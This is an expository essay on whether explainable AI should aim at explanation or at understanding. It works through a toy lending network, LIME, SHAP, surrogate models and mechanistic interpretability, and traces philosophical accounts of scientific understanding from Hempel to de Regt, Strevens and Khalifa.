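# Understanding versus Explanation as the Goal of Explainable AI

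## What it means to explain or to understand an AI system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field that develops methods for making machine-learning systems intelligible to people. It exists because many of the systems that predict best are very hard to understand, even for their builders. Doctors and parole officers work with such systems, and people affected by a decision often want to know how it was made. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of philosophical work on XAI, Beisbart and Räz (2022) point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by an algorithm.

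Philosophers disagree about what would count as success in explainable AI (XAI). Some think it should aim at explanations, some at understanding, however it is reached, and others at both, because they consider the two equivalent. Readers need a rough idea of what a neural network is, and a few terms, to follow this disagreement.

### Weights that anyone can read

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The results go on to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. In older, rule-based software, a programmer decides what the program will answer,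 whereas the makers of a neural network decide only how many units it has, how they connect, and what procedure adjusts the weights during training until the outputs match a large set of examples.

A network can be small enough to write out in full. Suppose a lender compares the income an applicant states, x1, with the income in the tax record, x2, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its network has two units in the middle layer and one score y at the end:

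h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = 1 − h1 − h2

The network approves when y > 0.5. If x1 is the larger input, the middle unit h1 equals the gap between the inputs and the other middle unit, h2, is zero. If x2 is larger, the reverse is true. So h1 + h2 is always the gap, y is 1 minus the gap, and the network approves when the inputs differ by less than 0.5. An applicant with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.2 scores 0.3 and is rejected, while one with x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4 scores 0.8 and is approved. If applicants were spread evenly over all possible pairs of inputs, the network would approve three quarters of them.

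Real networks differ from this one mainly in size, but size matters a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code are enough to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training leaves it with millions of weights. Its makers have a complete description in one sense, because they can print every weight and recompute every intermediate value. Yet Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

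Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained neural network is hard to understand because its full description is too long and nobody knows how to shorten it. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found a comparable list for the board game Go. Image recognition looks more like Go. Engineers who tried to shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier for a person to read. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that this is because most of what a network learns is detail about a complicated world. They leave open that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing a trained network briefly, and researchers have since traced parts of the computation in much larger networks.

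Beisbart and Räz identify two obstacles to understanding an AI system. The first, which they take from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that the computation has too many steps for a human to follow in reasonable time. The second is that scientists cannot easily match the activity of the units to features that people recognise, such as an ear or a whisker. A very patient reader could overcome the first obstacle but would still face the second. An opaque model is therefore one whose behaviour people cannot follow even when they can read every number in it. Secrecy is a different problem, which a company could solve by publishing its code, but both obstacles would remain.

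### One output, the whole model, or the world

The rejected applicant with inputs 0.9 and 0.2 wants to know the reason for one output. A local explanation of that output is that the two figures were 0.7 apart and the network rejects anyone whose figures differ by 0.5 or more. An auditor who wants to know how the network treats everybody needs a global explanation, which holds over all or most inputs. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as the difference between a model's behaviour and its functionality, and holds that one can explain a particular behaviour without understanding every weight and dependency inside the model. That claim is easy to accept when an input is critically influential, but less so when thousands of inputs interact.

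A request to explain a single output can also combine two questions. *Explainability Through Systematicity* distinguishes how the output came about from why anyone should accept it. The lender's rule answers the first question for our applicant but not the second, because it does not show whether people whose figures diverge are dishonest or have merely changed jobs.

That last matter concerns applicants and their lives, the part of the world the model is about. Scientists often care about this most. A dermatologist with a network that recognises melanoma, for example, may want to learn about melanoma. Beisbart and Räz report the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that our poor grasp of the network's insides need not prevent this. She holds that we are limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how the model relates to the thing it models. When other evidence firmly ties the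 network's classifications to the disease, limited knowledge of the network can be enough.

The philosopher John Greco's distinction between the object and the vehicle of understanding helps to keep these aims apart. The object is the thing a person understands, and the vehicle is the representation through which they understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a good map of Midtown Manhattan, which is normally a vehicle for understanding its object, the layout of the streets. The network is the object for the auditor, while the dermatologist uses it as a vehicle for understanding a disease. The claim that opaque models can give us understanding may therefore be true of tumours and false of networks, so readers need to know which one a writer means.

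### Explaining and understanding

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) uses an example to show that a person can know why something is so without understanding why. Someone may have heard many times on the news that greenhouse gases such as carbon dioxide are warming the planet, but never wondered how. That person could not say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption on the scale of Krakatoa in 1883.

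The explanandum is the thing to be explained, here the fact that the planet is warming. The explanans is what explains it, here the rising concentration of greenhouse gases and the physics by which they trap heat. The person lacks explanatory understanding, or understanding-why. Many philosophers test for it with what-if questions, like the two about Krakatoa and human activity, which ask what would have happened had something been different. Objectual understanding is understanding of a subject matter or a system. A climate scientist who understands the climate sees how air, oceans and ice depend on one another, and can therefore answer questions about many explananda, including questions nobody has asked before. Both kinds of understanding require grasping connections, which goes beyond accepting a sentence as true and which philosophers often analyse as a set of abilities.

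The two kinds are hard to separate in practice. For example, anyone who can answer the Krakatoa question already knows a fair amount about the atmosphere.

A state or activity is factive if it requires truth. Knowledge is factive, since nobody can know that it is raining when it is dry. On the traditional view, explanation is factive too, and both explanandum and explanans must be true. On this view, someone who blames recent warming on a brightening Sun has not explained it, even if the account is satisfying. Whether understanding is factive is less settled. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, most authors take understanding-why to be factive but disagree about how many false beliefs objectual understanding is compatible with. The question is pressing for XAI because nearly all its methods simplify.

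### The main kinds of method

An engineer can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a model that people can follow from the start, such as a short decision tree. Most XAI methods are post hoc, meaning they explain what a finished model does without changing it. The applicant with inputs 0.9 and 0.2 can show how these methods differ.

Feature attribution assigns each input a share in one output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many slight changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear formula, giving most weight to the closest variations. For our applicant, the formula would show the score falling as x1 rises and climbing equally fast as x2 rises. The signs would swap for an applicant with x1 = 0.2 and x2 = 0.9, so the formula holds only locally. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff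 among players. It applies the rule to the difference between this output and the average output. If the two inputs vary evenly and independently, the average score is two thirds. Our applicant's 0.3 is about 0.37 lower, and SHAP assigns about 0.22 of that shortfall to x1 and 0.15 to x2. LIME gives x2 a positive weight and SHAP gives it a negative share, but the two results are consistent, because the applicant's low x2 reduced the score and a higher x2 would have raised it.

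A counterfactual statement describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, for example "If x2 had been above 0.4, the network would have approved." Many computer scientists call these statements "contrastive explanations", but Páez objects. A contrastive explanation answers "Why p rather than q?" and has to cite facts. A statement about what would have brought q about is hypothetical, so he does not count it as an explanation.

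A surrogate model is a simpler model that engineers build to imitate an opaque one in a form people can follow. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree. For example, the rule "reject only if one input is above 0.75 and the other below 0.25" gives the same answer as the lender's network on 87.5 per cent of all possible inputs, but it wrongly predicts approval for an applicant with inputs of 0.9 and 0.3. Mittelstadt finds it confusing to call the surrogate itself an explanation, as the field often does. He treats it as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original.

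Mechanistic interpretability tries to find the parts and computations inside a network that produce its behaviour. In the lender's network, this means going from the formulas to the observation that one middle unit measures how far x1 exceeds x2 and the other measures how far x2 exceeds x1. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, compare this work to discovery in the life sciences. They recommend it because, they argue, methods that explain a system piece by piece fail to show how the whole works.

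The manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) provisionally links explanations of single predictions to understanding-why, and global surrogates to objectual understanding. This pairing is only a first approximation, since an attribution does not produce understanding-why if the applicant still cannot answer any what-if questions.

### What the dispute is about

Part of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for software that explains itself, defines an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding of something in a given context and for a given goal. Under that definition, any method that aids understanding is explanatory. Páez thinks this usage makes the term meaningless, and he uses "explanation" only as philosophers of science have, to mean a true account that cites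 causes, laws or probabilities.

Disagreement remains even when everyone agrees on what the word means. In the lender's network, the full calculation and the short rule are equivalent, so the short rule is both true and easy to follow. In a network with millions of weights, the full calculation is true but far too long to follow, and a surrogate short enough to follow is false in places. Beisbart and Räz call this a dilemma, because explanations of such networks seem to be either too complicated or false.

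Páez responds by giving up the demand for explanations in the traditional sense and arguing that XAI should aim at understanding. A simplified model can provide it, much as a subway map does by distorting distances but getting the stations right. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, keep the long, true account and argue that it already explains the output by the standards of four established theories of scientific explanation. They say that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being one, so the remaining task is to make existing explanations understandable. Kareem Khalifa, writing about science in general, holds that understanding means knowing a good explanation or coming close to it. On that view, XAI could not give up explanation and still provide understanding.

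These positions have different consequences when a lender gives a rejected applicant a simple, slightly wrong account of a large network. For Páez, the applicant may understand the decision, provided the lender also says where the account is inaccurate. For Khalifa, whether the applicant understands depends on how close the account is to a correct explanation. Erasmus and colleagues would ask which fuller explanation the simple one was made from.

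## How understanding became a philosophical subject (1948–2017)

The dispute over the goal of XAI repeats an older one about science, in which explanation was once suspect. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) recount that physicists such as Ernst Mach and Pierre Duhem judged theories by how well they described the facts, and cared little whether they explained anything. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim did much to change this in 1948 by giving explanation a strict logical form.

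On their deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means "involving laws"), to explain an event is to deduce a description of it from at least one general law and a list of particular circumstances, all of them true. Suppose a sealed steel cylinder of gas stands in the sun and its pressure rises by a tenth. The law is that the pressure of a gas at fixed volume is proportional to its absolute temperature. The circumstances are that the volume stayed the same and the temperature rose from 300 to 330 kelvin. On this model, deducing the pressure rise from the law and these circumstances completely explains it.

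Hempel deliberately left the person who wants to know why the pressure rose out of this account. As de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner point out in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (2009), he and Oppenheim recognised two senses of "understanding". One is a feeling of empathic familiarity, which they thought neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation. The other is showing that an event is a special case of a general regularity, which the deduction about the cylinder already does. Hempel added in 1965 that an explanation lets us understand an event by showing that we should have expected it. He thought that what people find comprehensible was a matter for the psychology and pragmatics of explanation (how particular people use it), not its logic. He wanted explanations to be as objective as the evidence for a theory, and a deduction can be valid even if a student cannot follow it.

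Wesley Salmon rejected the deductive model but gave understanding much the same secondary role. A well-known problem with the model is that deduction can run in the wrong direction. Given the laws of optics and the position of the Sun, one can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, but also the height from the shadow, and few people think that a shadow explains why a pole is ten metres tall. In Salmon's 1984 account, explanations describe the causal processes that produce an event, and we understand the event when we see how those processes produce it. In the cylinder example, the process is molecules striking the walls. Salmon gave understanding more weight in his later work, but de Regt and colleagues count his approach among those that assume understanding follows automatically from a good explanation.

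### Friedman's complaint and Trout's warning

Michael Scriven had objected as early as 1962 that an explanation that makes nothing clearer to anyone should not be called an explanation. He also denied that bringing in understanding would make the theory of explanation subjective, writing that knowledge and understanding "are, in fact, tested in examinations".

Michael Friedman's paper of 1974 had more influence. He complained that a theory of explanation ought to tell us "what kind of understanding scientific explanations provide and how they provide it", and that Hempel's did not. Having grounds to expect something is different from understanding it, since a falling barometer gives us good reason to expect a storm but no idea why storms occur. Friedman argued that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. His example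 was the kinetic theory of gases. Before it, physicists had to accept separately how the pressure of a gas varies with volume and temperature, how fast gases diffuse, and how much heat they absorb. With it, they could derive all three from the claim that gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Philip Kitcher later reworked the idea, arguing that a theory unifies phenomena by letting us derive many of them with the same few patterns of argument.

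Friedman agreed with Hempel that what counts as an explanation must not vary with the tastes of scientists or historical periods. So he located understanding in the power of theories to unify, which doesn't depend on who is looking at them. This leaves out part of what he had asked for, because a student can learn by heart that the kinetic theory unifies three laws and still have no idea what will happen to the cylinder in the sun. De Regt and colleagues think that gaining understanding from an explanation is an achievement in its own right, which takes ability.

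In 2002 the philosopher J. D. Trout gave the best reason for keeping people out of the theory of explanation. People often take the sudden feeling that something makes sense as a sign that they have found the right explanation. Trout argued that well-known psychological biases can produce that feeling too. These include hindsight bias, which makes people who know how something turned out think they could have foreseen it, and overconfidence. Past scientists felt they understood things they were wrong about, and they could not tell from the feeling that they were wrong. Trout concluded that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and is not a reliable guide to truth.

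De Regt took Trout to be dismissing understanding altogether as irrelevant to knowledge. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, a reply in Trout's defence, calls this a fundamental misinterpretation. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* gives the reply some support by attributing to Trout the view that understanding is an objective property of a person. Trout was criticizing the feeling of understanding, and de Regt agrees with him about that. Others are less critical of the feeling. Stephen Grimm, for instance, argues that it is conditionally reliable. New information tends to produce the feeling when it fits what a person already believes, so the feeling is about as trustworthy as those beliefs.

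### De Regt's criteria

The philosopher Henk de Regt worked out the most developed alternative, first with Dennis Dieks in 2005 and then in his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017). He separates three things that the earlier debate had conflated. *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025), which applies his criteria to a dispute in quantum physics, lists them as the sense of understanding, the understanding of a theory and the understanding of a phenomenon. De Regt sets the first aside and explains understanding a phenomenon in terms of understanding a theory.

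Hempel accepted that science aims to explain. *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* (2009) argues that science cannot achieve this aim without the pragmatic matters he excluded. Newton's laws do not mention pendulums, so to explain a pendulum's swing, someone has to decide what to treat as a point, which forces to neglect and which approximation to use. No rules settle these decisions. People can therefore use a theory to explain things only if their skills suit it.

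Kareem Khalifa, who reviewed de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2017, finds a gap in the first step of its argument. Some empiricists value explanations only as a means of getting the observable facts right, so they would deny that explaining is an aim of science in its own right. De Regt does not say enough about what makes something such an aim to answer them. The argument is stronger against Hempel and Salmon, who did want explanations.

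De Regt calls the fit between a theory and its users intelligibility. He defines it as the value scientists attach to the cluster of qualities that make a theory easier for them to use, in at least one of its representations. These qualities may include simplicity, familiarity, a causal story, unifying power, or the possibility of picturing what happens. On this view, Salmon's mechanisms and Friedman's unification are tools that help some scientists with some theories.

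Two criteria complete De Regt's account. Under the first, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory and meets the basic values of empirical adequacy (agreement with what people observe) and internal consistency. Under the second, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations. This second condition is sufficient but not necessary, as De Regt leaves room for theories that are intelligible in some other way. He designed this version for the mathematical sciences, especially physics.

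### The gas worked through

De Regt illustrates the second criterion with the kinetic theory of gases. In this theory, a gas is a large number of molecules in rapid motion, its heat is the energy of that motion, and its pressure comes from the molecules hitting the walls. When the gas in the steel cylinder is heated, the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must go up. When the gas is squeezed into a smaller space at the same temperature, each patch of wall takes more hits, so the pressure also goes up. Anyone who can reason like this has recognised two characteristic consequences of the theory without doing a calculation.

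The exact calculation shows what the reasoning captures. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall head-on at speed v and bounces back changes its momentum by 2mv. If the opposite wall is a distance L away, it returns after a time 2L/v. Its average push on the wall is the first quantity divided by the second, mv²/L. Adding up the pushes of N molecules moving in all directions, and dividing by the area of the wall, gives

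P = Nm⟨v²⟩ / 3V

where V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of the squared speeds. The speed enters twice, once because faster molecules hit harder and once because they come back sooner, just as in the verbal account. When the temperature rises by a tenth, speeds rise by nearly 5 per cent. The hits are then nearly 5 per cent harder and nearly 5 per cent more frequent, which makes a tenth in all.

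Hempel's deduction from the gas law gives the same tenth. But someone who knows only the gas law can do little except apply it, while someone who can reason about the molecules can say what would happen if the container were a balloon or had a small leak.

Qualitative reasoning cannot answer every question about a gas. If the gas is replaced with one whose molecules are heavier, at the same temperature, the new molecules hit harder at any given speed but also move more slowly. Working out how these effects balance takes the formula. Temperature fixes the average energy, and hence m⟨v²⟩, so the effects cancel and the pressure stays the same. De Regt asks only for characteristic consequences and does not list them, so how many of these questions a person may fail and still count as understanding is a matter of judgement.

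The same test separates two people who look at the lender's network. One has noticed that only the gap between the two incomes matters, and can tell at once that adding the same amount to both changes nothing. The other has only the list of weights, and can get the same answer by calculating the score twice but must calculate again for the next question.

### Skill, history and action at a distance

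A theory can become intelligible without changing, because its intelligibility depends on its users' skills, and scientists acquire those skills in a particular time and community. The history of gravity is one of de Regt's main cases. For followers of Descartes in the seventeenth century, explaining a motion meant saying what pushed what. They held that a whirlpool of fine matter carried the planets round the Sun. Newton's *Principia* of 1687 gave a law for the force between any two bodies but did not explain that force by one thing pushing another. Christiaan Huygens, the leading physicist on the Continent, thought the principle of attraction absurd. Newton himself wrote in 1693 that no competent thinker could believe that matter acts across empty space with nothing in between.

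Huygens had found the idea of forces that act at a distance absurd, but during the eighteenth century physicists became used to reasoning with them. Someone with that training sees without calculation that a planet would have to move faster to stay in the same orbit around a heavier Sun, or that the Moon pulls more strongly on the near side of the Earth than on the far side. By 1847 such forces had become the standard of intelligibility, and Hermann von Helmholtz could write that nature would be completely comprehensible only if physicists could trace all phenomena back to attractive and repulsive forces between bodies.

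The standard for understanding changed over time, and at times it differed between colleagues. Lord Kelvin said that his test of whether we understand a subject in physics was whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory did not meet that test. De Regt and colleagues describe how, in 1926, physicists in Copenhagen and Göttingen believed they could understand atoms with matrix mechanics, a theory that offers no picture of what happens in space, but most other physicists disagreed. Erwin Schrödinger held that we cannot understand what we cannot comprehend in space and time, while Werner Heisenberg thought a theory that nobody could visualise might serve perfectly well.

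Huygens is a harder case for de Regt than he first appears. He could follow Newton's reasoning very well, accepted that the pull towards the Sun weakens with the square of the distance, and worked out his own figure for the flattening of the Earth. Newton's theory was therefore intelligible to him by the criterion of recognising consequences, even though he called its central principle absurd. De Regt could reply that Huygens was rejecting a claim about what exists in nature, which is separate from his ability to use the theory. But then historical complaints about action at a distance are weaker evidence about intelligibility in de Regt's sense, because many of the people who complained may also have been able to use the theory.

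### Is understanding relative to a period, and can it be false?

Friedman would have objected that de Regt makes understanding depend on the changing tastes that a theory of explanation should exclude. This is partly correct, since on de Regt's account the same explanation can give understanding to physicists in 1800 but not to those in 1690. But understanding can depend on the group without the group deciding whether it understands. Similarly, whether a text is readable depends on who reads it, but others can check whether a given person can read it. Scriven's remark about examinations applies here too.

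The two basic values, adequacy and consistency, set a further limit. The Cartesian whirlpools were easy to picture, but Newton argued that they would not move planets in the way astronomers observed, and intelligibility cannot make up for that. Because De Regt treats adequacy and consistency as values, scientists may rank and apply them differently from case to case, and Khalifa points out that this makes them easier to satisfy. He worries about just-so stories, which are made up to fit the known facts. Such stories can be adequate, consistent and easy to use, but it is hard to see why they should give anyone understanding.

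De Regt tries to exclude intelligent design by arguing that nobody can use its principles to construct specific explanations that fit the facts. Khalifa doubts that this works, because de Regt also has to include psychology and sociology, whose theoretical principles de Regt himself describes as only loosely circumscribed.

The omission of truth from both criteria is deliberate. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, argues that understanding a phenomenon is the ability to use a theory to predict how the system will behave, so the theory must above all be intelligible. His main reason is historical. If understanding required truth, much of past science, and much of present science with its idealized models, would have given nobody any understanding.

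The kinetic theory looks like a good example. Its simplest form treats molecules as points that exert no force on one another, which is false. Ludwig Boltzmann, one of its creators, had to defend it against colleagues who resisted the atomic view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, he stressed from the 1880s onwards that the atomic view gave at best an analogy or picture of reality. He could use the picture skillfully while leaving open how much of it was true.

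Someone who holds that understanding requires truth can reply that gases do consist of molecules that hit the walls of their containers, and that this true part explains the rising pressure. Newton's law of gravity is likewise very nearly right for planets, although general relativity has replaced it. Electron spin, which de Regt's book discusses under the heading "the power of visualization", is harder to answer this way. In 1925 George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit accounted for puzzling features of atomic spectra by imagining the electron as a tiny rotating ball. The picture cannot be right, since the ball's surface would have to move faster than light, yet it led physicists to a property that electrons really have. Still, it is unclear whether the picture gave them understanding or only helped them find a theory that did.

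### The place of explanation in the criterion

De Regt's 2017 criterion for understanding requires an explanation, so it does not support the idea that we can have understanding and give up explanation, though readers who come to him from XAI may expect it to. Lawler, in *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, reads him as holding that nobody understands why something is so without some explanation of it, but that an explanation can fail to give understanding because the theory behind it is unintelligible. This fits the view of Erasmus and colleagues rather well, since they hold that we lack only understanding of neural networks, not explanations.

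In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez uses another part of the theory, following de Regt in judging whether people understand a system by how successfully they use it. That idea can stand without the first criterion, but then dropping explanation needs a separate argument. De Regt's wording has also varied. The criterion he and Dieks stated in 2005 requires an intelligible theory of the phenomenon and does not mention an explanation, and his 2015 paper refers to predictions. A reader who relied only on those versions could easily miss how closely he ties understanding to explanation.

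Petri Ylikoski, who also thinks of understanding in terms of abilities, gives a reason for keeping understanding tied to explanation. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* he observes that a person may predict what an object will do, and handle it well, without being able to make that knowledge explicit. Science, he argues, requires people to communicate what they understand, and so requires the ability to explain.

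De Regt's demand is also mild. He takes explanations to be arguments only in a broad sense, and he denies that they all share one form. He even accepts that, in some contexts, the length of a shadow explains the height of a flagpole. Lawler adds that de Regt's intelligibility criterion commits him to saying that citing a correlation can give understanding. By these standards many outputs of XAI methods might qualify as explanations, so an XAI researcher could keep de Regt's requirement without giving up much. Páez uses the word "explanation" more strictly, so he would have to give up much more to keep it.

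### From physicists to machines

A group of physicists, chemists and computer scientists brought the criteria into discussions of AI. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. They argue that it would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to know how the predictions come about and to develop a feeling for their consequences. To make this precise, they use the 2005 version of de Regt and Dieks's two criteria. They chose this theory because it lets them judge whether scientists have understood something by what the scientists can do with it, whatever method produced it.

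By this standard, a great discovery may bring no understanding. If a computer found the best material yet for storing energy, chemists would gain understanding only if they could use the underlying principle in other cases without computing everything again. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues took the same view of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, calling it an oracle that did not directly provide understanding but might help people reach it.

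Krenn and colleagues collected accounts from dozens of scientists and distinguished three roles that a computer might play. It can act as a microscope, by revealing what experiments cannot reach, or as a source of inspiration. One group simulated ammonia under very high pressure and expected a dense packing of ordinary molecules, but found alternating layers of NH2 and NH4. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a process familiar from acid-base chemistry, and chemists can now apply the idea to other materials under pressure without a simulation. In that case, people did the understanding. In the third role the computer itself would understand, and Krenn and colleagues found no example of this.

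They did propose ways to recognise such a machine. It would have to grasp the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and apply them in new contexts, or be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their test of the second ability, a human or machine teacher explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the two separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their explanations across a range of non-trivial cases, the teacher has understood the theory.

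De Regt's condition about exact computation is hard to apply to machines. He wrote it for people, who cannot do millions of multiplications in their heads and need another way to see a theory's consequences. A neural network reaches every answer by doing millions of multiplications. Presumably the machine must avoid only the theory's own computations, such as following every molecule of the gas, but then someone has to decide which shortcuts count as recognising a consequence and which only calculate it with less computation. A test by teaching avoids this difficulty.

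De Regt has since helped design a test of understanding that repairs faults Lawler found in his 2017 criterion. She noted that the criterion mentions no person who understands, so an explanation that somebody wrote and nobody else ever read would satisfy it. It also doesn't allow for degrees, although de Regt says that understanding comes in degrees. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024), Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues assess how far an agent, human or artificial, understands a phenomenon. They look at whether it has a sufficiently complete representation of the phenomenon, whether it can produce consistent and empirically adequate explanations, and how many correct inferences it can draw about what would happen if things were different.

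Barman and colleagues suggest measuring these abilities with three kinds of question. For the cylinder of gas, an examiner might ask what the pressure is, why it rose, and what would have happened if the walls had been elastic. They propose that scientific communities build a benchmark from such questions. They accept good answers from any kind of system, arguing that we also judge students by their answers and rarely inspect the mechanism that produces them.

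A reviewer asked why the what-if questions would not be enough. Barman and colleagues replied that a system that fails them may still understand something, and that the easier questions would show how much. They also assume that anyone who can answer what-if questions should be able to answer why-questions. That is plausible for students, but a network that has learned only to predict pressure from temperature and volume can give correct answers for any number of altered inputs and still be unable to answer why-questions.

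## Whether understanding requires an explanation (2003–2023)

De Regt holds that nobody understands a phenomenon without an explanation of it, and that the theory behind the explanation must suit the people who use it. Some philosophers accept the first claim but not the second, and think that understanding why something happens is just firmly grasping a correct explanation of it. Their opponents have looked for people who understand something but have no explanation of it, and some argue that understanding a whole subject differs from being able to explain particular facts.

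### The simple view

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, sets out what he calls the simple view, on which a person has scientific understanding of a phenomenon if and only if they grasp a correct scientific explanation of it. On this view, an explanation is a set of propositions with a certain structure. For Hempel, the propositions must form a deduction of the explanandum, while for a causal theorist they must describe what made a difference to it. To grasp the explanation is to grasp that the propositions are true and fit together in the required way.

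Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing the propositions in it. Suppose a student knows Newton's laws, and a reliable teacher has told her that they entail Kepler's laws about the orbits of the planets. She then knows every proposition in the explanation and knows that they form a deduction. But Strevens thinks she doesn't understand Kepler's laws if she cannot see how the deduction goes or has only a hazy idea of what Newton's second law means. In 2013 he did not try to say what grasping is; in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024) he proposes that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it.

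This later proposal makes understanding partly a matter of ability, which brings Strevens closer to de Regt. But in 2013 Strevens rejected the stronger demand that a person be able to build the explanation from its parts. Many people understand the tides but could never have worked out an explanation of them from the physics of gravity. Strevens counts the ability to build an explanation as strong evidence of understanding, but requires only that a person see how the phenomenon follows from the explanation.

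Theories seem to be a problem for the simple view, because physicists understand general relativity even though, if it is a fundamental theory, nothing deeper explains it. Strevens answers that they understand *with* relativity, meaning that they can use it to explain a range of phenomena, or at least follow such explanations. The explanations only have to be ones that would be correct if the theory were true. A historian can therefore understand phlogiston theory, the old account of burning as the release of a substance, although the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion. Nobody understands why relativity is true, and Strevens thinks perhaps no one ever will.

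### Khalifa's theory of degrees

In 2012 Khalifa claimed that a theory of how people know scientific explanations can capture, without loss, everything philosophers need to say about scientific understanding. Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, a book of 2017, turns the claim into a theory of degrees. Other things being equal, one person understands why p better than another if she

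- grasps the explanatory nexus of p more completely, or
- grasps it in a way that more closely resembles scientific knowledge.

The explanatory nexus of p is the set of correct explanations of p together with the relations between them. For q to explain p correctly, p must be at least approximately true and q must make a difference to p, which usually means that p would have been different if q had been different. Khalifa deliberately leaves two further conditions open. Realists may require that q also be approximately true, while antirealists may require only that q be right about what people can observe. Each field may also add its own standards, such as requiring causes or mechanisms.

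His example is the blue of the sky, which has many contributing factors: blue light has a short wavelength, air molecules scatter it in all directions, the Sun emits some colours more strongly than others, the upper atmosphere absorbs violet, and human eyes are more sensitive to some colours than others. A person understands better by grasping more of these factors, the more important ones, or the same ones in more detail. Understanding also depends on grasping how the factors are related. Someone who thinks the short wavelength and the scattering are unrelated causes understands less than someone who sees that molecules scatter blue light strongly because its wavelength is short.

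The comparison with scientific knowledge depends on how a person came to believe an explanation. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. People have scientific knowledge of an explanation, for Khalifa, when their belief in it is safe because of what he calls scientific explanatory evaluation. They consider plausible rival explanations, compare them by the best available methods and evidence, and let the comparison decide what they believe. Ylikoski (2019), in a review of *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, lists six measures of how close someone comes to this:

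- how many plausible alternatives the person has considered
- how many of them the person has compared by scientific criteria
- how scientific those criteria are
- how safe the resulting beliefs are
- how accurate they are
- in how many ways the person can use the explanation to reach scientific goals

The lender's network from earlier rejects an applicant with figures of 0.9 and 0.2. The gap between the figures could explain the rejection, or the network may reject anyone whose tax record shows a low income. An auditor thinks of both explanations and submits a test application with 0.2 in both places. The network approves it, so the auditor gives up the low-income explanation, having now gone through Khalifa's three steps. An applicant who takes the auditor's word believes the same explanation but understands the rejection less well.

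Khalifa's own case comes from particle physics. In the late 1960s James Bjorken found mathematical "scaling laws" for how high-energy electrons scatter off protons. The physicist Emmanuel Paschos complained that "nobody seems to understand what this scaling means". According to de Regt and Höhl's review of *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, Khalifa traces the lack of understanding to two faults in Bjorken's explanation. It left out the underlying microphysics, and it had too little experimental evidence. Richard Feynman fixed the first fault by supposing that protons contain smaller parts, which physicists later identified with quarks. Scientists fixed the second by comparing Feynman's model with its rivals and finding it better.

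De Regt can account for the same case in his own terms, since Feynman's picture also let physicists reason visually and without exact calculation. Khalifa replies that such intelligibility is only a means to ordinary hypothesis testing, but de Regt and Höhl think this does little justice to what Paschos wanted. The case can hardly settle the dispute, because the new model improved the detail of the explanation, the evidence for it and its ease of use at about the same time.

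### How little is enough

A person minimally understands why p if they believe that q explains why p and this belief is approximately true. They need not have compared rival explanations, and their belief may be true by luck. Khalifa defines ideal understanding as understanding that is logically impossible for anyone to surpass. How close someone must come to this ideal for it to be correct to say that they simply "understand" depends on the context. Khalifa says his understanding of why his car moves is good enough for driving in Vermont, but not by the standards of a repair shop.

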